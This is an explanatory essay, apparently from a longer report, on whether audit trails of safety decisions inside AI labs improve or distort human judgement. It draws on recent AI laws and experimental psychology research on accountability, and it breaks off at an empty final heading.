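# Whether audit trails improve or distort safety decisions inside AI labs

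## What do AI labs record about safety decisions, and who reads it?

An audit trail is a lasting record of who decided what, when, on what evidence and after which objections. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, increasingly keep audit trails of safety decisions, including whether a model is too dangerous to release, which safeguards it needs and who may approve it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that open parts of these records to regulators, auditors or the public. In September 2026, six companies also promised the White House that outside auditors would check their safety controls.

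Whether the records improve the decisions is an open question. Psychologists have studied for decades how people think when they expect to have to justify themselves, and the results are mixed.

### The records one release leaves behind

A hypothetical lab has finished training a model and wants to launch it in six weeks. It starts with automated tests, and each run adds a line to a test log with the model version, test name, score and time. In the second week, a team of testers tries to make the model cause harm, which is known as red-teaming. In 5 of 60 long conversations, the testers get usable help with breaking into a hospital's network. They describe what they tried and found in a red-team report. Engineers then add a filter, and when the testers repeat their attempts, only one succeeds.

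The safety team now writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team argues that the filter stops nearly every attempt and that staff who monitor the live model will catch the rest. A researcher who reads the draft objects in a chat channel that the testers wrote only in English, so nobody knows how the filter performs in other languages. The head of safety replies in a meeting that the lab can accept that gap for a month. The next day he approves the launch in the company's release system, on condition that the testers try ten more languages within thirty days. His approval is the deployment sign-off, the recorded permission to release a model or use it inside the company.

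The test logs, the red-team report, the safety case and the sign-off will probably survive for years. The objection is in a chat channel that may delete old messages, and only the people at the meeting remember the reply, which nobody wrote down. An outsider who later opens the sign-off will find a condition about languages but no sign that anyone argued against launching.

### Automatic logs and written records

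*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), a study of how record-keeping changes the organisations that do it, distinguishes passive from active record-keeping. In passive record-keeping, software logs events automatically, as with the test log. In active record-keeping, a person must supply something software cannot observe, such as the reason for an action. The red-team report, the safety case and the sign-off are all active records. Their writers choose what to include and how to word it, and they can picture the reader as they write. Automatic logs also involve judgement, because somebody chooses which tests to run and which events to log, but once running they leave much less room to slant the record. If the prospect of a reader changes behaviour, the change should therefore appear mainly in the written records and the decisions they justify.

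Automatic and manual records are both common outside AI labs. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems in fields such as commerce and finance. In 87% of their organisations, software recorded information about the system automatically, and in 47% people also kept some records by hand.

### When a record makes someone answerable

A record alone does not make anyone accountable. Chappidi and colleagues take their model of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. It has three parts: an actor who owes an account, a forum to which the actor owes it, and a relationship that lets the forum examine the account and respond. In the invented release, the head of safety is an actor. The chief executive is a forum if she can ask him why he launched without the language tests and can act on the answer. Logs that nobody has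 the right or the time to open have no forum. A forum can also exist without a record, as when a manager questions a colleague closely in a corridor and nobody writes it down.

Psychologists study the same relationship from the actor's side. They define accountability as the expectation that one may have to explain and justify a decision to someone who can respond with approval, blame or sanctions. The audience is the person or body the decision-maker has in mind. On this definition, whether the decision-maker expects a record to be read matters more than whether anyone reads it. An approver who believed an auditor would open his sign-off may have thought differently as a result, even if nobody ever opened it. If he never imagined an investigator, one who finds the file three years later cannot have influenced his decision.

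A single launch decision can have many audiences, and they differ in what they see and what they can do about it.

| Reader | What usually reaches them | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Nearly everything, including chats and meetings | Overrule a decision; promote or dismiss the people who made it |
| Board of directors | Summaries from executives and auditors | Question executives, order changes, replace the chief executive |
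| Internal auditors | The records they need to check that staff follow the rules | Report failures to managers and the board |
| Embedded evaluators, members of an outside organisation who work inside a lab with access to its people and records | What their agreement with the lab covers | Give an outside judgement, within agreed limits on publication |
| Regulators | Published documents, incident reports, confidential summaries | Ask questions; seek penalties |
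| Courts | Whatever the parties bring or the court orders them to produce | Impose penalties or award compensation |
| Investors | Public statements and financial filings | Sell, vote, or sue over misleading statements |
| The public, including journalists and researchers | Published documents and leaks | Criticise, stop using the product, press lawmakers |

Managers see more of a lab's decision records than anyone else, and they often want the launch to happen. Regulators have no stake in the launch date but mostly see summaries. How much the newer laws change this depends on whether they require labs to publish information about their decisions or to keep the actual decision records.

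### What the law requires as of December 2026

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its stricter requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of the risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule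 they set. The public has no right to see the summaries sent to that office.

In the invented release, these duties would let the public learn how the lab makes launch decisions in general and roughly what its tests found. They would not require the lab to record who approved the launch, who objected or what answer the objector got. The duty to keep documents applies only when a company blacks out part of a published document, in which case it must keep the full text for five years. The law also puts some indirect pressure on companies to keep more, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that hopes to rely on that exception will want notes of what it knew at the time.

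The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats most of California's duties, often word for word, but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have required developers to maintain detailed testing records, according to PYMNTS, a business news outlet, and to keep unredacted copies of their safety protocols for as long as a model was in use plus five years. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) that repealed the article containing these requirements. The transparency and reporting sections that replaced it do not require developers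 to keep testing records.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under its SB 315, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks both the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law, and explains each deviation (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor checking whether the lab followed its own framework could thus plausibly ask for the sign-off and the safety case. The public will get a "high-level summary" within 30 days (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

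The Illinois law also gives employees a way to raise dissent with leadership in writing. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employees who use it and send officers and directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But summaries of the law by lawyers and bill-trackers mention retention only for narrower categories of records. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions it for audit results, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* mentions it for unredacted information, which developers must keep for five years.

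The EU's AI Act deals more directly with record-keeping, though mostly with records of systems rather than decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that Article 12 requires automatic logging in "high-risk" systems so that regulators can check whether a system operated as intended. Articles 53 and 55 cover general-purpose models, including those of the frontier labs. They require developers of the most capable models to maintain technical documentation of training and testing, document their adversarial tests and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for these models, which companies may sign to show that they comply, covers the decision more directly. Signatories undertake to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models that justifies accepting the remaining risk and describes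 how they decided to go ahead. The regulator would then see the head of safety's reasoning as the company describes it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the December announcements list as SpaceX. Each has since agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), though the auditors have no deadline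 for finishing. The four layers add readers inside and outside the company but don't specify which decisions a lab has to record.

### A proposal for logging the decisions themselves

In January 2026 Ojewale and colleagues, computer scientists at Brown University, proposed recording human decisions in the same file as automatic logs. Small pieces of software inside the tools for training, testing and running a model log events such as the end of a test run or a change to a live model's settings. People use a short form to add approvals, risk waivers (permission to depart from a standard safeguard for a limited time or scope) and attestations (statements that testing is complete, for example). Each human entry names the owner of the decision and gives the reason or statement, the model or deployment it applies to, any conditions, and links to supporting documents.

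To expose later tampering, the software computes a digest for each entry, a string of characters that depends on the entry's exact contents and on the digest of the entry before it. If someone edits an old approval, its digest no longer matches, and a checking program detects the change. But with digests alone, a company that controls the whole file could edit an entry and recompute the digests from that entry onward, or delete the newest entries, and the file would still pass the check. For stronger protection, Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and timestamps from outside services.

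In the invented release, this design would preserve the sign-off, its condition and the test runs behind it in one timeline. It would preserve the objection less reliably, because none of the three kinds of human entry is for dissent. The researcher's point about languages would enter the file only if the head of safety mentioned it in his reason for approving or linked to it. A lab could adjust the form's fields to include objections. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source prototype to show that the logging is feasible. They did not study people using it, and they leave the question of whether the availability of an audit changes behaviour to future field experiments.

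### Two rival expectations

Many supporters of such records expect them to make people more careful. If the head of safety knows that an auditor will read his reason for approving the launch, he may look for the weak point in the safety case before the auditor does, and ask for the language tests before the launch instead of a month after it. Looking for weaknesses in one's own view before others point them out is called preemptive self-criticism.

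Records might instead make people protect themselves. The same head of safety may collect the test results that support a release date he has already promised, write a reason that will read well, and ask the researcher to raise her next worry by phone to keep it off the record. He might also hold back a model he believes to be safe, because a delay is easier to defend than an accident.

Chappidi and colleagues found signs of both effects in their survey. Of the 100 respondents, 22 said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, in many cases for the better; one described colleagues who recorded orders and customer details more carefully. In the same survey, 23 said that employees had pushed back against the record-keeping or tried to evade it. One respondent had seen people change large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then change it back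 after the audit. These are second-hand reports from people outside the frontier labs, most with no more than five years' experience, so they can't show which effect would be larger in a lab, but they do make the second hard to dismiss.

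## When does having to justify a decision improve thinking?

A survey can't separate the effect of keeping records from the effect of being the kind of organisation that keeps them. Careful companies may record more, and a company in trouble may start recording only after something has gone wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who will have to justify a decision. Typically, they tell some participants to expect to explain their answers to another person, and tell the rest that nobody will connect the answers to them. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the expectation of having to explain caused the difference.

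Psychologists have run hundreds of these experiments, and the results look contradictory. Some people think harder when they have to justify themselves, while others tell the audience what it wants to hear or become more stubborn. Philip Tetlock, who has worked on the question since the 1980s, proposed that the response depends mainly on whether people know what their audience thinks and whether they have already taken a position. In 1989 he and two colleagues tested this in a single experiment.

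### One experiment, four audiences

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on new nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. Participants had a few minutes to write down their thoughts, and they rated each policy on seven-point scales from unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good.

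The researchers varied the audience. One group heard that their answers were anonymous and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. The other three groups expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. One of these groups knew nothing about the partner's views, one expected a consistent liberal and one expected a consistent conservative.

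They also varied the order of the tasks. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and others rated the policies first. Everyone knew from the start whether they would have to justify themselves, so the order changed only whether they had taken a position before writing.

Two trained coders scored each set of written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. The score depends on how many distinct sides of an issue the writer considers and whether the writer connects them. One participant, who scored 1, called capital punishment barbaric, cited the commandment against killing and could not see why others had trouble understanding this. Another, who scored 3, thought some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person, and did not connect the two considerations. A third, who scored 5, explained why victims and criminals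 would see the matter differently, then supported execution only where guilt was certain and the crime especially vicious. Nobody scored 7. The coders scored only the structure of the reasoning, so a writer could score high or low on either side of the issue.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position taken first | Liberalism of ratings, thoughts written first | Liberalism of ratings, position taken first |
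|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote before taking a position, expecting an audience with unknown views raised the average complexity of their thinking from 1.56 to 2.05. Audiences with known views made no clear difference. Among people who had already taken a position, expecting an audience with unknown views lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39. Taking a position made people's thinking simpler only when they also had someone to defend it to. Those who expected no audience scored about the same whether they wrote before or after taking a position.

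All of these averages are near the bottom of the scale. Coders give a 2 when a writer hints at a second side, with a qualifier or an admission of uncertainty, but doesn't develop it, so even the most self-critical group was, on average, only hinting at the other side. The results were slightly different on a second measure, the share of each person's thoughts that fell on one side. There, people who expected a conservative partner were as balanced as people who expected a stranger.

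The ratings also shifted, but only for people who had written first. They gave more liberal ratings to a liberal audience (5.49, against 4.80 with no audience) and more conservative ones to a conservative audience (4.37). The ratings of people who rated the policies straight away barely shifted. This surprised the researchers, who had thought of conformity as a shortcut people take to avoid thinking. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that those who wrote first used the time to imagine their partner's point of view and absorbed some of it.

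Given that finding, a longer review may not protect against pressure from above. A safety team that knows its chief executive wants to launch may spend three weeks on the evidence and produce a thorough, well-argued case for launching.

### Why the same person can respond in three ways

Tetlock and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of what each situation makes easy. If people haven't taken a position and can't tell what the audience wants, they have to prepare for objections from any direction, so they look for flaws in their own reasoning first, which is called preemptive self-criticism. If they do know what the audience wants, they already have an acceptable answer and can move towards it, which is conformity to the audience. Once they have taken a position in front of others, changing it would make them look weak or inconsistent, so they put most of their effort into defensive bolstering,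 or finding reasons why they were right.

People can also mix these responses. Someone facing an unknown audience might examine both sides and still drift towards what they guess the audience believes. And people who move towards an audience's view don't always believe it. In an interview by Beck (2017), *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt the audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. A record made during such a shift would show what the writer was willing to tell that audience, which may differ from what the writer believed.

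Older experiments on people with more at stake fit the same account. Tetlock and colleagues cite research in which negotiators found it harder to compromise when they expected to justify the result to the people they represented, who they knew usually favoured a tough line. Tetlock and colleagues also cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors. If a board closely questions executives about a launch they have already announced, the executives might therefore defend the launch better without making a better decision about it.

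Participants in the 1989 experiment were mostly liberal and wrote down 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones. Liberals who expected a conservative partner were less self-critical than conservatives who expected a liberal one. The cause is uncertain, but Tetlock and colleagues attribute the difference to the liberal surroundings rather than to how liberals and conservatives think. If they are right, people who hold the majority view in their organisation may feel less need to examine it, even when they expect to face a critic.

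### The conditions for helpful accountability

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research of the time and set out when people are most likely to think hard and self-critically. People need to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience that meets all of these conditions:

- They don't know its views.
- It wants an accurate answer.
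- It cares about how they reach their judgement, more than about any particular result.
- It is reasonably well informed.
- It has a legitimate reason to ask.

Each condition rules out an easier response. People can satisfy an ignorant audience with a shallow argument, and an audience that wants a particular result by supplying it. Legitimacy matters because people resist questions from someone they think has no right to ask. Beck quotes a warning from one of Tetlock's reviews that people who sense an illegitimate attempt to influence them may assert their views more vigorously or disengage from the task. In the same interview, Tetlock added that people must respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

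Few of the people who read a lab's safety records meet all of these conditions. The chief executive is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask, but the head of safety usually knows what answer the chief executive hopes for. A regulator has a legal right to ask, but staff may doubt that it understands the model. An outside auditor probably comes closest, at least in the first year. After two or three audits, staff will know the auditor's views from the objections the auditor tends to raise.

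Timing may be the hardest condition for a lab to meet. Telling people early that someone will check their work isn't enough. In the 1989 experiment, the participants who rated the policies first also knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves, but their thinking still became simpler once they had taken a position. In the invented release from the previous section, the lab had set a launch date six weeks away before the testers found anything. A reviewer who promises that date in the first week may spend the other five defending it, even if the rules clearly state that an auditor will read the file.

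### A more favourable verdict, and why it differs

Tetlock, summarising the field, told Beck that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reached a more positive conclusion in a larger review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which covered 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found many desirable effects on how individuals decide and behave, but warned that the findings don't always apply to public organisations.

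The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Tetlock asked which arrangements make people more self-critical and less biased, while the 2019 review covered a much wider range of effects. The accompanying list of studies (Aleksovska 2019) includes experiments on fraud judgements by auditors, bargaining, job interviews and the training of 10- to 12-year-old footballers. Many of these have little to do with whether people weigh evidence well. The most common effect was that accountable people took longer to decide. Extra time is usually welcome, but people can use it to bolster their existing views as easily as to criticise them.

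Researchers who want to know whether accountability can reduce a bias often tell participants before the task that they will have to justify their decisions, and hide the audience's views from them, because theory predicts that accountability will work under these conditions. Companies have no reason to set up accountability in the same way, so the share of experiments with good results is a poor guide to the share of workplaces where accountability helps.

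The early research also came from a small group of researchers. According to Hall (2015), a later review, Frink and Klimoski searched the management and psychology literature in 1998 and found fewer than 50 references to accountability, about half of them from five researchers and their colleagues. The field has since grown a great deal, but the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock listed in 1999 come from that earlier, narrower work.

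### Complex thinking can still be wrong

A high complexity score doesn't make a decision correct. Participants in the 1989 experiment answered questions about contested policies, so nobody could mark their answers right or wrong. Someone who balanced five considerations might have weighed them badly and reached a worse answer than the participant who dismissed capital punishment as barbaric.

Other experiments did use tasks with correct answers, and in some of them accountability helped. Tetlock and Kim had earlier asked people to predict how others had responded to a personality test. Accountable participants made more accurate predictions and had more realistic confidence in them. Complex thinking suited this task because people make mistakes on it when they ignore inconsistencies in another person's answers. Tetlock then looked for a task where taking more into account would do harm.

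Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, told 160 undergraduates about a student called Robert and asked them to predict his grade average. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he was cheerful, his friends thought him honest, he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and he had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a separate check, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these extra details useless for predicting grades. Half of the participants expected an interview about how they had used the information, and the rest were told that their answers were confidential.

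The researchers measured how far each prediction fell from 3.0, roughly the average grade at Berkeley. When unaccountable participants knew only Robert's study hours, their predictions were 0.58 points from the average, and adding useless details reduced that distance to 0.32. Psychologists call this the dilution effect: irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. For accountable participants, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11, so they had almost stopped using the study hours, the one fact that mattered. The same people also judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, on an 11-point scale, with similar results. Useless details reduced the distance from the midpoint from 2.35 to 1.45 for unaccountable participants and from 2.55 to 0.45 for accountable ones.

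Accountable participants gave more weight to all the details they received, whether or not they were relevant. Caution could have produced similar numbers, since people who expect questions might avoid extreme predictions. Tetlock and Boettger could rule this out as the main explanation because they gave another group relevant details as well, such as Robert's enjoyment of intellectual activities. In that group, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than unaccountable ones (0.78 against 0.67 in the grades task). Their written thoughts show how they connected irrelevant details to the prediction. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial.

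Tetlock and Boettger themselves point out that it is debatable whether these people made a mistake. In ordinary conversation, speakers leave out what is irrelevant, so a participant could reasonably assume that the researchers mentioned the tennis for a reason. The instructions told participants that they might not find the information useful, but that may not have been enough to overcome the habit of assuming it was relevant.

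This defence gives little reassurance about safety cases, because an approver can just as reasonably assume that everything in the file is there because it matters. Suppose the file for the invented release contains the red-team result, in which the testers still got past the filter once, along with forty pages on the model's exam scores, polite tone and speed. If reviewers behave like these undergraduates, the ones who expect an audit will try hardest to find meaning in the forty pages, and will give less weight to the red-team result. A short file might protect them from this mistake better than a complete one. This is a guess from an experiment with about 20 people in each of the main comparison groups, though the effect appeared in two quite different tasks.

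### When experts answer to different bosses

Ten years later, the marketing researcher Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied people whose jobs involve justifying decisions. Brown recruited staff from several advertising agencies for a simulated meeting about 12 ads. They first judged each ad privately, then saw consumer research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how informative the research was and whether the staff expected to answer for their predictions.

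Having to justify their decisions made the departments differ more in how they used the data. Research staff and account staff, who deal with the agency's clients, relied on it more, while creative staff, who write and design the ads, relied on it less. Brown's explanation is that people conformed to their own supervisors' idea of a good decision. Supervisors in research and account services tend to favour numbers and analysis, while those in creative departments tend to favour empathy and personal judgement. Brown warns that this conformity can make it harder for a group from different departments to agree.

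An audience can thus influence the answer without revealing its opinion of a product, because everyone knows what kind of argument it respects. Something similar could happen in a lab if the evaluation team reports to a manager who trusts test scores and the security team reports to one who trusts attack scenarios. As the audit approached, each team would rely more on the kind of evidence its manager trusts. The file would then contain more of both kinds, but the teams might disagree more than if nobody had asked them to justify anything.

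Brown's results on irrelevant evidence are more encouraging. When the consumer research was uninformative, accountable staff gave more weight to their own judgement, whereas the undergraduates in the dilution experiment tried hard to find a use for worthless details. Experience may help people recognise weak evidence, or a poor study may just be easier to discount than an irrelevant fact about tennis.

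The professionals did worse on confidence, though. Accountable advertising staff grew more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate, while Tetlock and Boettger's accountable undergraduates had become slightly less confident. One possible reason is that the advertising staff had judged the ads in private before they saw the research, so they had a position to protect. Brown's experiment can't show whether this is the reason. Still, its results give outsiders a reason to be wary of a confident tone in a sign-off, since the pressure that produced the record may also have produced the confidence.

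### From brief tasks to expert teams

Most of the evidence comes from people unlike the staff of an AI lab. Thomas Schillemans, who co-wrote the 2019 review, reports that 83% of the experiments it covered took place in laboratories and 73% used students. He also reports that accountability consistently had larger effects on students than on professionals. For that reason alone, an AI lab should expect smaller effects than the classic experiments found.

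*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* also reports three experiments that Schillemans ran in the Netherlands, with 86 students, 77 professional regulators, and 85 judges and other legal professionals. He modelled them on Tetlock's 1983 experiment, in which students judged a murder suspect. Schillemans's participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semi-public organisation, half pointing to mismanagement by its chief executive and half pointing away from it. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified the rating from memory.

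In the first two experiments, the accountable participants read in their instructions that someone would assess their judgement. This had no effect, and when Schillemans talked to participants afterwards, he found that some had missed or disregarded the notice. He made accountability harder to overlook for the legal professionals, some of whom expected to explain their judgement face to face to their peers and professors. These participants recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer mistakes about it, but they were no more likely than the others to weigh the evidence on both sides in a connected argument. This last result is the closest to the 1989 complexity score, but the two are hard to compare directly because Schillemans used a cruder measure, based on whether people wrote connected reasoning or a string of bullet points.

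His failed first attempt is useful to designers of audit trails. A line in a release policy telling staff that an auditor may inspect their files resembles the notice that the regulators overlooked. An embedded evaluator who will question staff in person is closer to what worked. If these comparisons hold, the effect of a record may depend less on how much it contains than on whether its writer expects to meet someone who will read it.

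Expertise helped participants in these experiments get facts right, but it did not help them weigh evidence evenly. Students made about twice as many factual mistakes as the regulators, and almost half of the regulators made none, compared with 8% of the students. Both groups gave too much weight to the evidence they had read last, and the regulators did so slightly more. Schillemans notes that the regulators may have done better on the facts only because the task was familiar to them.

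Even his most realistic experiment differs a great deal from a launch decision. The legal professionals worked alone, for a short time, on an invented case, and risked nothing worse than embarrassment in front of their peers. A safety reviewer works with a team for weeks, may lose a job or a bonus over the answer, and expects to face the same readers again. Higher stakes could strengthen self-criticism, but they could equally strengthen conformity or bolstering, and the brief experiments don't show which. Reviewers in an AI lab also answer to several audiences at once. Tetlock told Beck that researchers control who answers to whom in experiments, while people outside them juggle many audiences and try to influence them in turn. He added that too many audiences can lead to paralysis.

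The predictions about conformity and bolstering probably apply to companies better than the one about self-criticism. Conformity and bolstering require only a known audience or an earlier commitment, both of which are common in companies. The self-critical response requires several conditions at once, most of which someone has to arrange deliberately. An audit trail introduced without much thought is therefore more likely to produce the harmful effects than the helpful one, although the smaller effects among professionals suggest that it will often change little.

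Intelligence agencies face a similar problem, since their analysts must judge uncertain evidence for political leaders who want answers. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe three forecasters who must judge which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. All three are equally good at telling guilty countries from innocent ones, but they differ in how much evidence they need before raising the alarm. Having to justify their judgements may change that threshold without changing their skill. Forecasters who fear missing a weapons programme will raise more false alarms, and those who fear false alarms will miss more programmes. Similarly, if a lab starts recording its safety judgements, its reviewers might block more or fewer launches without getting any better at telling dangerous models from safe ones. Tetlock and Mellers advised the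 agencies to test new accountability rules in controlled field trials, one phase at a time, and to adopt them widely only if the good effects outweigh the bad.

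## Should reviewers judge how a decision was made or how it turned out?

One of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for helpful accountability is an audience that cares more about how people reach a judgement than about any particular result. Process accountability means judging how someone made a decision, while outcome accountability means judging how it turned out. In the invented release, an auditor judging the process would ask whether the head of safety had read the red-team report and why he accepted the gap in the language tests. An auditor judging the outcome would wait to see whether anyone used the model to break into a hospital's network.

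Early experiments mostly supported judging the process. Several later ones found smaller benefits or none, and in the longest one, people judged on outcomes did better than those judged on process. Whether these findings apply to an AI lab depends partly on how often the lab finds out if its decisions were right.

### The early experiments, and attempts to repeat them

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways to stop people from putting more money into failing projects. Participants who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions invested less additional money than those who expected to be judged on the results. This is probably because people judged on results need the project to recover, while people judged on their reasoning can stop and explain why.

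Reviews still cite this finding in favour of process accountability, but it may not be reliable. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment as closely as they could and found no effect. They tried again with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, and again found none.

Simonson and Staw had also found that people let go of losing projects more readily when they set a minimum target in advance and agreed to change course if the project missed it. The failed replication tested accountability, so it doesn't count against this method. A lab could use it by deciding, before testing starts, how many successful attacks would postpone the launch.

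Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, asked people to judge the attitudes of others and to say how likely their judgements were to be right. According to a review of this research by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, participants who answered for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the judgements rated 70% likely to be right are right. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that outcome accountability puts people under stress without helping them, but there is little evidence for the stress. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, knew of only one study that had measured it, and stress levels in that study were similar under process and outcome accountability.

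The kind of task also seems to matter. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) asked people to predict the popularity of phones for the elderly from features such as colour and shape. In one version, each feature raised or lowered popularity by a fixed amount, so people could work out a rule. In the other, the features didn't simply add up, and remembering similar phones was more useful than looking for a rule. Process accountability led to better predictions in the first version. For the second, Patil and colleagues say that outcome accountability helped, but Sluga, who consulted one of the original researchers, reports very similar accuracy under both standards.

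A launch decision can resemble the second version. If the filter in the invented release is weak in other languages and the staff who monitor the model read only English, a single attack in French could get past both. A reviewer who rated each safeguard separately and added up the ratings would miss this shared weakness.

Sluga repeated the simpler version of the phone task with participants from the same pool. Process accountability again seemed to help, but the effect was about half as large and the statistical evidence was weaker. Calibration was similar under both standards, unlike in the 1996 experiments.

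Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no benefit from asking people to justify how they made a judgement. In two experiments, with 144 and 110 people, participants judged how poisonous invented insects were from features such as leg and wing length. In the first, some participants had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgements clearly enough for another person to reproduce them. Those who had to explain their judgements were no more accurate than those who didn't, whether or not the features' effects on toxicity simply added together. Everyone could earn money for accuracy, so the experiments show what having to explain adds when people already have a reason to be accurate.

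Some recent results are more favourable. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking study of how people choose projects to fund, and reports better decisions under process accountability. Still, the failed and weakened replications suggest that a lab should expect only a small benefit from asking reviewers to explain their reasoning.

### What employees know about their evaluators

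Patil and colleagues doubt that even this benefit would carry over to most workplaces. In most of the experiments, participants knew they would have to explain how they reached a judgement, but not which methods their evaluators considered good. That uncertainty encourages self-criticism, just as an audience with unknown views does. Participants who answered for outcomes often knew the standard, such as the prediction of a statistical model. The experiments therefore compared a vague standard with a clear one while also comparing process with outcomes.

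Employees usually know what their evaluators want to see. Organisations write down their procedures and teach them to newcomers, and people eventually stop questioning them. An employee can then satisfy her evaluators by following a procedure without asking whether it works, and if something goes wrong, she can say she followed it. Tetlock and Mellers report a similar worry about intelligence agencies, where analysts may put their effort into convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous instead of into understanding the world.

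The Illinois audits described earlier may create this problem, because auditors will check whether companies follow rules that the staff already know. If the lab's framework requires red-teaming but doesn't mention languages, the head of safety could comply fully by testing only in English.

Few experiments have tested the objection directly. *Accountable for What?* reports one in which 151 public administration graduates chose between three projects to reduce plastic waste and justified their choice. Some had detailed criteria, some had general criteria and some had none. If known rules discourage effort, people with detailed criteria should have spent the least time and reasoned the most simply. The differences between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance, and a follow-up with 84 students was inconclusive. Both experiments were too small to detect a modest effect, and using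 a list of criteria in a short exercise is only weakly comparable to spending years inside an organisation. Sluga's review gives better support to the narrower claim that people who answer for outcomes perform better when evaluators expect a particular method that doesn't suit the task.

Patil and colleagues also argue that people infer what their evaluators think of them from how they are asked for reasons. A request to "help us to understand why you see things as you do" suggests curiosity and respect, while an instruction to defend one's views suggests suspicion. In most of the process experiments, participants expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that their contribution mattered. Participants who answered for outcomes often had no such interview, and some just earned a bonus for good results. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may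 therefore have come from feeling respected, which Patil and colleagues consider plausible but could not test directly.

Experienced staff may take a detailed checklist as a sign that managers doubt their competence. Patil and colleagues cite research in which close monitoring that signalled distrust made people less creative, less trustworthy and less willing to do more than their job required. If the same holds in AI labs, an embedded evaluator who asks the head of safety to help her understand his decision may learn more than one who tells him to defend it, even if both use the same form.

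### Ten months of forecasts

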